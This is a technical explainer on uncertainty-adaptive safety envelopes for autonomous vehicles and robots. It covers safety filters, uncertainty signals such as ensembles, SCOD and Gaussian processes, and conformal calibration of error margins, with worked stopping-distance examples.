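# Uncertainty-adaptive safety envelopes for autonomous systems with learned components

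## What an uncertainty-adaptive safety envelope is

An uncertainty-adaptive safety envelope is a set of limits on the states and actions of a robot, road vehicle or aircraft. The limits tighten when a learned component looks unreliable and relax when it looks reliable again. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a network that estimates distances from camera images or a policy that chooses steering angles. Learned components often outperform classical designs, but engineers can rarely prove how large the errors will be, and the errors tend to grow in conditions that the training data left out. Engineers therefore put a separate safety layer between the learned component and the brakes or motors to enforce the envelope. In the simplest designs, the envelope stays fixed after deployment. An adaptive envelope changes during operation in response to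 an uncertainty signal, a number that should rise when the learned component is likely to be wrong.

### A car, an obstacle and an error margin

Suppose a car's learned perception reports a stationary obstacle *d* metres ahead, with an error of up to ε metres. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The obstacle may be as close as d − ε, so the car can be sure of stopping only if v²/(2a) ≤ d − ε. The highest speed that satisfies this is

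v = √(2a(d − ε)).

(This ignores reaction time and assumes braking performance is known exactly.) With a = 5 m/s² (firm braking) and d = 40 m, the speed limit is 20 m/s when ε = 0, 17.3 m/s when ε = 10 m, and 10 m/s when ε = 30 m. Each extra metre of error lowers the limit by more than the one before, because the slope of the formula is −a/v. The limit falls by 0.25 m/s per metre of error at 20 m/s and by 0.5 m/s per metre at 10 m/s.

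Suppose the engineers must choose one fixed ε. If they choose 10 m and the true error reaches 30 m on a foggy morning, the car is doing 17.3 m/s with 10 m of road left and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If they choose 30 m to cover the fog, the car also does 10 m/s on clear days, when its perception may be good to within a metre and nearly 20 m/s would be safe. The permitted speed also falls to zero at a reported distance of 30 m, so the car stops 30 m short of every parked van.

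A fixed margin is therefore either wasteful or unsafe, depending on the conditions. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe the same dilemma for errors in a model of how a robot moves: a generous bound on the error shrinks the region in which the robot may operate, but if the real error exceeds the bound, the safety proof no longer applies to the robot. Human drivers deal with this dilemma by adjusting their margin to the conditions, and an adaptive envelope is an attempt to automate that adjustment. The British Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to be able to "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear", and to increase a two-second gap to at least double on wet roads and up to ten times on ice.

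### Safe sets, filters and backups

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, here the distance to the obstacle and the speed. Some states are failures, such as a collision. The safe set is the set of states from which some available control can keep the system out of failure from then on. It excludes some states that are not yet failures. For example, a car 40 m from a wall at 25 m/s has not hit anything, but it needs 62.5 m to stop, so it is outside the safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute safe sets by working backwards from the failures, which in its example are states where two aircraft are less than five miles apart. The method adds every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force a failure despite the best control. The remaining states make up the safe set.

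Control invariance makes the idea practical. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) requires it by definition, so that from every state in a safe set, some control signal keeps the whole later trajectory inside that set. Software can't check an infinite future, but it can check at each step that the system has not left the set.

Each state then has a permitted action set, the actions that the safety layer allows there. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the least restrictive version, in which the permitted set contains every action that keeps the next state inside the largest safe set whatever the disturbance does. With ε = 0, only full braking is permitted for the car at 40 m and 20 m/s. At 40 m and 10 m/s, the car may also coast or speed up a little.

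A safety filter enforces this by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it would leave the envelope. It needs a monitor to do the checking, a rule for replacing actions, and a backup controller, which is a simpler or more cautious controller that takes over when the main one is not trusted. The replacement rule matters for how the ride feels. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, simulate a vehicle 8 m from a wall at 6 m/s, with the same 5 m/s² brakes and a main controller that never brakes at all. One filter switches to the backup at the edge of the safe set, which means full braking from 3.6 m out. The other looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still meets a safety condition; by their formula it starts to brake about 6.6 m out, and more gently. (They assume perfect perception,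 so there is no ε in their version.)

Hsu and colleagues prove that a correct filter keeps the system safe under any main controller, provided the system starts in a state where the backup works and the filter never lets through an action that would make the backup useless. The backup may never run. One corollary, roughly the Highway Code rule, is that a robot that can always brake to a halt within the space it knows to be free will not hit anything in a static environment. The proof requires perception that never marks occupied space as free, which nobody can promise of a learned component. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a working filter needs beyond correct optimisation, starting with up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds.

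### Wrong on familiar inputs, right on unfamiliar ones

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more training examples would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that more data would not remove, such as the random scatter in a laser range reading. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike the data used to train or calibrate the component, and they are the classic source of epistemic uncertainty. OOD is easily confused with ODD, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. An input can be within the ODD but still unlike the training data, such as a mattress on a dry motorway at noon.

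OOD inputs are dangerous partly because the system can drift towards them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes this for safety filters trained inside a world model, a learned simulator of what will happen next. Where the training data are sparse, the simulator makes wrong predictions, including that some unsafe actions are safe. Training that rewards safe outcomes then favours those actions.

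A network can be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary image can be ambiguous, or noisy in the part that matters. If the training labels placed every cyclist two metres too far away, the network will repeat that mistake even on cyclists who closely resemble those in the training set, and nothing about the input will look odd. A lorry in a colour missing from the training set still has the same outline and size, so a distance estimate that depends on those will be fine.

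Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, found both cases. They trained a perception network on small circular obstacles, then simulated a small race car approaching much larger squares, triangles and stars. A safety filter with no error margin still got the car to its goal in 63.6% of 1,000 trials with these unfamiliar shapes, and the car collided in 18%. Reaching the goal shows only that the errors did no harm, not that the estimates were accurate. Their calibration data, which came from the same distribution as the training data, included cases where the uncertainty score was near zero but the error was not. They removed these outliers before setting the margin, because keeping them made the margin enormous everywhere else. That is reasonable for calibration, but it doesn't help a car that meets such a case on the road, where a margin that scales with the score will be close to zero. In the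 stopping example, the car would drive at 20 m/s towards an obstacle reported at 40 m but actually at 30 m, and hit it at 10 m/s.

### From the signal to the brakes

An adaptive envelope is therefore a sequence of steps, and it can fail at any of them. Calibration converts an uncertainty signal into an error margin, the margin determines which actions are permitted, and a backup controller takes over if no permitted actions remain.

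In an example with invented numbers, the car's perception software outputs a distance and an uncertainty score, and its error on calibration data never exceeded 5 m per unit of score. A score of 2 gives ε = 10 m and a speed limit of 17.3 m/s. If the score rises to 6, ε becomes 30 m and the limit drops to 10 m/s. The filter brakes the car to the new limit and lets it speed up again when the score falls. A sudden rise in ε can leave a moving car outside its new envelope, which is a separate problem. Yun and Azizan set their margin in much this way, from the largest ratio of error to score in the filtered calibration data. The margin can also be something other than a distance. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates a world model's prediction error during operation, turns it into a set of possible internal states, and has the filter plan for the worst outcome in that set.

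Systems differ most in what the margin does to the permitted actions, and there are four main ways to adapt.

One way is to tighten a constraint. The safe set stays as the engineers computed it, but the filter allows only actions that satisfy the safety condition by a margin that grows with ε. Yun and Azizan's filter works this way.

Another option is to resize the safe set itself by recomputing it for worse or better conditions. This suits errors in the model of how the machine moves. If the road may be wet enough to cut braking to 3 m/s², the safe speed at 40 m falls from 20 to 15.5 m/s even with perfect perception. Fisac and colleagues do this for a small drone that learns to fly near the ground. They use flight data to update the bound on unmodelled forces, and recompute the safe region from it. When they switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered, a check on the model's validity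 detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the region where the model had become doubtful.

The planner can also widen its margins by planning a path as if obstacles were bigger or other road users might behave in more ways. For example, it might pass a cyclist with two metres to spare instead of one. Hsu and colleagues review filters that adjust the assumed range of other people's behaviour as they observe it. They warn, in a point that applies well beyond this case, that such filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless one makes further assumptions about how people behave.

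Finally, the system can hand over control to the backup, which aviation engineers call the Simplex architecture. The backup can fail too if it depends on the component that has just failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) avoids this by restricting the backup to measurements that remain reliable after the alarm. It also constrains normal operation so that the backup always has a safe state it can reach, which for a drone could be standing still on the ground.

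In the stopping example, tightening, resizing and widening have nearly the same effect, a lower speed, but they differ more in real systems. All three can be gradual, and the learned component keeps working throughout, whereas a handover is abrupt and often ends the task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes this its main distinction, separating methods that preserve the task from methods that end it by bringing the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

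### Safety, stability and progress

A system is safe if it never enters a failure state. It is stable if it settles into the desired motion, such as driving in the centre of the lane or keeping a steady gap to the car in front. It makes progress if it is getting its task done. People often use "works" for all three, but an adaptive envelope can improve one while damaging another.

Hsu and colleagues point out that neither safety nor stability implies the other. A cruise controller that always settles at a 5 m gap is stable, but it causes a crash if it first overshoots by 6 m. A car can also weave between the lane markings forever without touching them, which is safe but not stable. A switching filter can cause similar oscillation when the main controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set and the filter keeps pushing back, making the commands chatter between the two. If every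 motion that starts in a region stays there and settles, and the region contains no failure states, then the region is a safe set. This is why engineers use so many tools from stability theory to prove safety.

Progress is easier to overlook than safety because a robot that never moves is safe as long as nothing around it moves. Stopping can still be dangerous elsewhere, such as in the fast lane of a highway. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. In the extreme case, called deadlock, the safety layer prevents harm but the system can no longer make progress.

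Yun and Azizan's race car experiment shows that filters with the same collision count can differ greatly in how often they reach the goal. With the unfamiliar obstacles, they tried two uncertainty signals in the same adaptive filter, and neither version collided in 1,000 trials. With one signal, the car reached the goal in 96.1% of trials and deadlocked in the remaining 3.9%. With the other, it deadlocked in 66.3%. The second signal was better at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but it rose so sharply on unfamiliar inputs that the margin ruled out almost every action. More caution didn't always mean less progress. The filter with no margin reached the goal less often than the first adaptive version because it deadlocked or crashed in more than a third of its runs.

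Wang and colleagues therefore measure task progress separately from safety when they compare filters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) also measures how often a filter blocks safe actions. The filters it studies are learned, so they can let through actions that lead to failure. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate network trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

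## How uncertainty is measured during operation

A car on the road can't measure the error in its distance estimate because it doesn't know the true distance. Its software can instead compute an uncertainty signal, which is a proxy for that error. Most of these signals measure, directly or indirectly, how far an input is from the training data. The main exception is a signal based on comparing the last prediction with what the car observes a moment later.

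### Novelty scores

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early robot of this kind. It steered using a neural network that interpreted camera images, and it used a second network, an autoencoder, to detect unfamiliar images. An autoencoder compresses an image *x* and then reconstructs it as x̂. After training on familiar images only, it usually reconstructs those well and others badly, so the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² can serve as a novelty score. When an image looked novel, the robot reverted to a cautious driving behaviour, so its safety envelope was adaptive but had only two settings. In familiar kinds of places, the robot could rely on the steering network and travelled 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone.

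Reconstruction error is a sum over pixels, so it doesn't reliably reflect what matters for driving. New wallpaper in a corridor can raise the error without affecting the steering, while a child at the far end covers too few pixels to raise it much. Some novel images are also easy to reconstruct, so they produce little error.

Newer methods tend to score a network's internal features instead of raw pixels, and they replace reconstruction with an estimate of how common such features were in training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses one such method, logpZO, as a baseline. The robot's policy first turns its observation into a list of numbers *e*, called an embedding. A flow-matching model, trained on embeddings of familiar observations, learns a velocity field *v* that carries random Gaussian noise to those embeddings. To score a new embedding,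 the software runs the flow backwards in a single step:

z = e − v(e), score = ‖z‖².

A familiar embedding is mapped to the region where noise samples normally fall, and an unfamiliar one is mapped further out. This requires one evaluation of the velocity network.

The same method works on other inputs. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) runs the flow backwards from a proposed action, given the current image, to measure how much the action differs from an expert's. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores the new camera view after the robot has acted, given the earlier views and the commanded action.

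STAC, another baseline in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, suits policies that plan several actions ahead and needs no model of the training data. At each decision, the software samples a batch of plans and compares them with the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. If the plans keep changing, the uncertainty score is high. The experiments used 32 to 128 sampled plans per decision. A policy that is consistently wrong will still get a low score.

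Larger training sets have not removed the need for such monitors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots will keep meeting unfamiliar conditions even as their policies improve. For a policy that starts from a model trained on internet data, it is often unclear which conditions count as familiar.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture that engineers train on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to drift apart elsewhere. Yun and Azizan use the variance of the outputs as one of their two signals:

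Unc(y) = (1/M) Σ ‖q_m(y)‖² − ‖μ(y)‖².

Here q_m(y) is the state that network *m* estimates from sensor reading *y*, μ(y) is the average estimate, and M = 5. If five networks place an obstacle at 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, the variance is 2 m². (The formula adds the variances of all the state's components, so in the race car experiment it sums square metres and square radians, and the choice of units affects which matters more.)

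The variance of the estimates was the signal that often deadlocked the race car. On the unfamiliar obstacles, it was often ten or more times its usual value. A tenfold rise in variance corresponds to only about a threefold rise in standard deviation.

Variance has another weakness when the networks predict what will happen next. Some outcomes are random, and networks that have learned from random outcomes may disagree for that reason alone. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two sources with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Their ensemble works inside a world model, which compresses camera images into an internal (latent) state *z*. Each of the K members takes *z* and a proposed action *a*, and outputs a Gaussian distribution f_k for the next latent state, with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The covariance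 is that member's estimate of the noise. The score is

u = H(f̄) − (1/K) Σ H(f_k), where f̄ = (1/K) Σ f_k.

H is Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the mixture f̄ includes both noise and disagreement. The average entropy of the members includes only the noise, so subtracting it leaves the disagreement, which is the epistemic part. In general,

H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log ∫ p(z)^α dz,

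and for α = 2 the divergence has a closed form that is quick enough for real-time use:

u = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ D(i,j)] + (1/K) Σᵢ log D(i,i),

D(i,j) = |Φ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ ΔᵀΦ⁻¹Δ), with Φ = Σᵢ + Σⱼ and Δ = μᵢ − μⱼ.

With two members, one dimension and equal noise σ, the score reduces to u = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)). If the two predictions are 2 m apart, the score is 0.38 when the noise is 1 m and 0.02 when it is 5 m, while the variance of the two means is 1 m² in both cases. The closed form also implies that the score cannot exceed log K, which is about 1.6 for five members. This limit is fine for an alarm, which is how Seo and colleagues use the score, but it makes the score less suitable for a margin that should keep growing with the error.

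They tested several signals on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, the arm succeeded safely in 58% of 1,000 trials and failed in 41%. With the divergence as the signal, it succeeded in 72% and failed in 20%. With ensemble variance, it failed slightly less often, in 18% of trials, but succeeded in only 54% and ran out of time in the rest. In this test, removing the noise from the signal helped the arm complete the task but did not improve safety.

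An ordinary ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run a network by the number of networks in the ensemble. Seo and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation by keeping the large world model unchanged and training five or ten small predictors on its latent states. *When World Models Lie* timed their filter at about 17 ms per step on a recent graphics card, no slower than a similar filter with no uncertainty signal. However, the small predictors' uncertainty may differ from the large model's.

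Ensembles miss errors that all their members share. Five networks trained on the same wrong distance labels for cyclists will agree on the wrong distance. *When World Models Lie* gives a clearer example, a simulated car whose world model learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground. A slippery patch was then added that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. None of the ensemble's members had trained on the faster motion, so their predictions remained similar. The divergence between them barely changed and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed.

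### Curvature of a single network

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method that adds an uncertainty score to a single network that is already trained. SCOD relies on the fact that training data tightly constrain some combinations of a network's weights but barely constrain others. If the output for a new input depends on the barely constrained combinations, the training data did little to determine that output.

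Take a network with one numerical output and unit noise variance. Let *g* be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a list of how far the output would move if each weight changed slightly. The Fisher information matrix for input *x* is then F(x) = ggᵀ. Its average over the M training inputs, F_D, is large in the directions that the data determine. A standard approximation, named after Laplace, turns it into a covariance for the weights:

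Σ* = ½ (M·F_D + I/(2τ²))⁻¹,

where τ is the spread that one assumes for the weights before training. The score is

Unc(x) = Tr(F(x) Σ*) = gᵀ Σ* g.

This approximates how much the network's output distribution would change, on average, if the weights varied as far as the training data allow.

For example, suppose a toy network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and all 100 training inputs were (1, 0). With τ = 1, the input (1, 0) scores about 0.005. The input (0, 1) scores 1 because its output depends entirely on w₂, and the training data contain no information about w₂.

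Real networks are too large for this to be done directly. TaxiNet, one of the test cases, estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading from a wing-mounted camera. It has 11 million weights, so Σ* would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. SCOD makes one pass through the training data, compresses the Fisher matrix with random projections (the "sketch"), and keeps the few most important directions, seven for TaxiNet. Dropping the other directions can only raise the score, so the approximation is conservative. Sketching 30,000 images took under half an hour.

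During operation, SCOD has to compute a gradient for each output. TaxiNet took 2.1 ms per image alone, 18.1 ms with SCOD, and 7.3 ms with SCOD applied only to the last 15% of the layers. An ensemble of five took 30.8 ms. The network was trained on images of clear mornings in a flight simulator, and the test was to distinguish these from cloudy, afternoon and evening images. Performance on this kind of test is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. The AUROC was 0.995 for full SCOD and 1.000 for both the ensemble and SCOD applied only to the last layers.

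SCOD was the other uncertainty signal in Yun and Azizan's race car, which rarely deadlocked when using it. SCOD's average score on the unfamiliar shapes was about 2.5 times its average on familiar data, a much smaller proportional increase than the ensemble's. The two methods' raw scores are not comparable before calibration, since SCOD averaged 4.28 on familiar data and the ensemble averaged 0.0145.

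The training labels enter SCOD's score only through the trained weights, so consistent label errors do not raise it.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a regression method that gives a standard deviation along with each prediction. Engineers often use one to learn the gap between a simple physical model and the real machine, such as an unmodelled force on a drone. The GP needs a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) uses the most common one:

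k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/(2ℓⱼ²)).

The amplitude *s* is how large the unknown function typically is, and each length scale ℓⱼ is how far one can move along coordinate *j* before the function changes much. Both usually come from a fit to the data and then stay fixed. The variance at a new point is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − q(x)ᵀ (P + ρ²I)⁻¹ q(x),

where P holds the kernel values between pairs of training points, q(x) those between *x* and each training point, and ρ is the measurement noise. With one measurement, s = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.80 one length scale away and 1.00 three length scales away. After that it stays flat. Far from the data a GP simply returns the amplitude it started with, and if the real function is much larger there, σ will not reflect it.

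The formula for σ also contains no measured outputs. In *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025), the mean depends on both the inputs and the outputs of the data, but the standard deviation depends only on the inputs. If a drone damages a propeller over ground it has flown many times, new measurements will shift the predicted force, but σ will remain small. A small σ is also unreliable if the kernel is wrong. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the claim that the true function lies within a few σ of the mean requires an appropriate kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that when engineers assume too low a limit on how complicated the function is, the theoretical safety guarantees no longer hold and numerical experiments show significant violations.

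An exact GP factorises a matrix with one row per measurement, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the kernel with a finite set of trigonometric features, which turns the problem into linear regression with uncertain coefficients. SCOD's score has the same algebraic form, with the network's gradient *g* in place of the features.

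### The gap between prediction and observation

The slippery patch that the ensemble missed was easy to detect by another route. At each step, the method in *When World Models Lie* compares the latent state ẑ that the world model predicted with the state *z* that its encoder infers from the new observation:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖.

This gap rose sharply as the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The gap itself costs almost nothing, because the world model computes both states anyway. (The filter's search for the worst plausible state is what raises its time per step to about 40 ms.)

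The gap reflects only the actions the robot has taken. For example, a car cruising at a steady 20 m/s on a wet road predicts its own position perfectly, so the gap is zero, even if it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the expected 5. The error appears only when the car brakes, and by then it needs 67 m to stop instead of 40 m.

Random events also widen the gap. In a hardware test in the same paper, a robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, and the gap spiked when the tomato bounced around in the pan. Some errors cancel out, because a consistent encoder mistake can appear in both the predicted and the inferred state. The encoder also takes ẑ as an input, so the state it infers is not a fully independent check on the prediction.

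### What the timing allows

The variance of a perception ensemble, SCOD and the novelty of an image are all available before the robot acts. Because they depend only on the observation, they give the same score for every action the robot might take next. A safety layer can use them to lower a speed limit or widen a margin, but not to determine which action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

The Jensen–Rényi divergence takes the proposed action as an input, and so does a GP that learns over states and actions together, as in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. With either, the safety layer can reject one action and accept another. It can also compute these uncertainty estimates on imagined futures. Seo and colleagues train their filter on imagined sequences of up to 20 or 30 steps and count high uncertainty as a failure, like a collision, so the robot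 can turn back before it reaches the unfamiliar state.

The prediction gap can be computed only after the system acts, as can the value-consistency residual used by ACoFi, another adaptive filter. These signals can change only the next decision, so the envelope must keep enough in reserve to survive at least one mistaken step. For example, a car at 20 m/s that checks ten times a second travels 2 m before the first gap appears. The signals do give the safety layer evidence about current conditions, including changes that leave the inputs looking normal. A system that can compute signals both before and after acting has good reason to use both, since the ensemble failed to detect the slippery patch and the prediction gap can't reveal a wet road until the car brakes.

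### Unfamiliar situations, familiar predictions

Checking whether a world model's predicted latent state is familiar can miss unfamiliar situations, because the model learns to produce states like those in its training data and may do so even when the situation is new. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a certain forbidden rectangle. When the model had to predict what would happen as the car entered the rectangle, it predicted a jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The predicted state looked normal, although the transition to it was abnormal.

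In one experiment, a separate safety filter was trained with each uncertainty signal, using data from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure region. The filter that used the density of the predicted state alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Scoring the current state and the action together raised this to 87%, and the Jensen–Rényi divergence raised it to 95%. However, the divergence-based filter also rejected 7% of safe states, compared with 1% for the filter based on predicted-state density.

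Scoring the step rather than its result may still not be enough over a long imagined future. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied world models of the same broad design on four simulated tasks such as running and balancing. Starting from unfamiliar states, the imagined sequences tended to drift back towards familiar parts of the latent space. Ensemble disagreement fell along the way, while the imagined motion remained far from what the real simulator would have done. An ensemble that predicted a robot's physical state directly behaved more helpfully, with errors and disagreement growing together. (Berger and colleagues treat the drift itself as an observation rather than an established result, since they identified it by inspecting plots.)

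The filter of Seo and colleagues partly protects against this, because its safety value is set by the worst moment of an imagined future. A single alarm as the car crosses into unknown territory is enough to mark the whole sequence as unsafe, even if the later steps raise none. A sequence that goes wrong gradually, with every step just below the threshold, would still pass the filter.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | When | Cost during operation | What it misses |
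|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Image | Difference between image and rebuilt copy | Before acting | One autoencoder pass | Small but important objects; novel images that are easy to rebuild |
| Flow-based density score | Features, a proposed action, or an outcome | Distance from typical noise | Before or after, depending on the input | One or a few passes through the flow | Errors on common inputs |
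| Ensemble variance | Sensor reading, or state and action | Spread of the predictions | Before acting | One pass per member | Shared errors; mixes noise with ignorance |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | Latent state and proposed action | Disagreement with noise removed, at most log K | Before acting | K small predictors | Shared errors; slow drift in imagined futures |
| SCOD | Sensor reading | Sensitivity to weights the data left free | Before acting | One gradient per output | Consistent label errors |
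| Gaussian process variance | State, or state and action | Standard deviation, at most the amplitude *s* | Before acting | Grows with the data unless approximated | Changes in the machine at familiar states; a wrong kernel |
| Prediction gap | Predicted and inferred states | Distance between them | After acting | Almost none | Actions not yet tried; errors common to both states |

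## How a score becomes an error bound

An uncertainty score has no natural unit, so a car can't use it directly to decide how many metres to leave in front of an obstacle. To convert the score to metres, engineers have to compare it with measured errors. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this while assuming very little about the learned component. Gaussian processes have their own error bounds, which depend on assumptions about the function being learned.

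### Split conformal prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained network and a separate set of calibration cases that played no part in the training. Suppose engineers drive past 99 obstacles whose true distances they have surveyed, and record how far off the car's perception was each time. They want a margin that will be too small for only 5% of new obstacles. The rule is to sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take number

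⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the target miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 95th smallest of the 99. If it is 8 m, then ε = 8 m, and the speed limit for an obstacle reported at 40 m is 17.9 m/s.

A counting argument justifies the margin. If the error on the next obstacle and the 99 old errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5/100. This result doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

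Lower target miss rates require more data. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration errors, because with fewer the bound would have to be larger than any recorded error. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The 5% is also an average over all conditions. If one calibration case in 20 was foggy, the margin could fail in every foggy case and no others, and the miss rate would still be 5%. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well. With 99 errors in the calibration set, the true miss rate of a particular margin typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

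To make the margin follow the conditions, engineers can divide each calibration error by the uncertainty score *u* that accompanied it, and apply the same rule to the ratios:

s = |error| / u, ε = q·u,

where q is the 95th smallest ratio. Gibbs and Candès do something similar with share prices, dividing the error in each day's predicted volatility by the prediction itself. The earlier stopping example used a margin of this form, with q = 5 m per unit of score.

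The guarantee holds even if *u* is a random number unrelated to the error. The margin would still cover 95% of new errors, but its width would not depend on their size, so good coverage is not evidence of a good signal. By the same counting argument, Yun and Azizan's margin, which uses the largest ratio, would have a miss rate of 1/(n + 1) if they had not removed the outliers first.

### Calibrating on whole trajectories

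Perception errors tend to persist across video frames. If fog makes the error large in one frame, it will probably be large in the next, so frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another. In the extreme case, where the error is the same throughout each drive, 99 drives of 200 frames each provide only 99 separate pieces of evidence, not 19,800.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat each whole trajectory as one calibration case. They calibrate an alarm threshold for the uncertainty score, but the procedure also works for errors. For each of N recorded trajectories, they find the level that the score stays below in all but a fraction α_trans of the time steps. The threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α_cal)⌉-th smallest of these N levels.

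With N = 99 and both fractions at 5%, a new drive from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. In a drive of 200 steps, this allows up to ten steps above the threshold, and they may be consecutive. Setting α_trans to zero would cover every step of 95% of drives, but it would raise the threshold, which would then be based on the worst step of each drive.

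### False alarms and missed alarms

The calibration data determine which mistake a conformal guarantee limits. When a margin is calibrated on measured errors, the guarantee limits how often an error exceeds the margin, which is the kind of mistake that causes collisions. Seo and colleagues could not calibrate their alarm that way because nobody has a labelled collection of unforeseen situations. They used only familiar trajectories, so their guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off on familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it misses. A monitor that ignored its input and raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would have the same false-alarm rate and miss 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

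The guarantee does not limit missed alarms, as the simulated car with the forbidden rectangle shows. Seo and colleagues calibrated every signal on the same held-out data, but the resulting filters identified anywhere from 56% of unsafe states, using predicted-state density, to 97%, using ensemble variance. To get a similar guarantee for missed alarms, engineers would need to calibrate on unfamiliar inputs, and that guarantee would cover only future inputs exchangeable with those. Calibrating on fog recordings, for example, would help little with detecting a mattress on the motorway.

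An error margin also covers only cases that are exchangeable with the calibration data. Gibbs and Candès review two earlier remedies. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, for example by counting foggy cases more heavily on a foggy night. This requires knowing how much more common such inputs have become, and it assumes that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. The other widens the margin enough to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. Both require knowing in advance how far conditions can change.

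### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced, replaces that knowledge with feedback. The software keeps a record of past errors and sets the margin at their (1 − α(t)) quantile. After each step, it checks whether the margin held and updates

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miss rate, and λ is the step size. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next margin, and a hit raises α(t), which narrows it.

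*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 to run its filter, ACoFi, on a simulated car. With these values, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when there are four hits for every miss, a miss rate equal to the 20% target.

The rule needs no exchangeability because α(t) can't run away. If it falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, the next step can't be a miss, and α(t) rises again. The mirror image happens above one. Gibbs and Candès show that α(t) therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the first T updates gives

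number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/λ.

The last term is bounded, so its share of the total shrinks as T grows. This leads to their finite-time bound,

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + λ)/(λT).

With ACoFi's values and α(1) = 0.2, the right-hand side is 17/T. The 17 comes from the case of too few misses. The limit on too many is tighter because the lowest possible value of α(T+1) is −λ, so the equation above gives at most (α(1) + λ)/λ = 5 misses beyond the target. A run of 100 steps, which takes ten seconds for a car that checks ten times a second, can therefore contain at most 25 misses (and at least 3), rather than the 37 that 17/T alone would allow.

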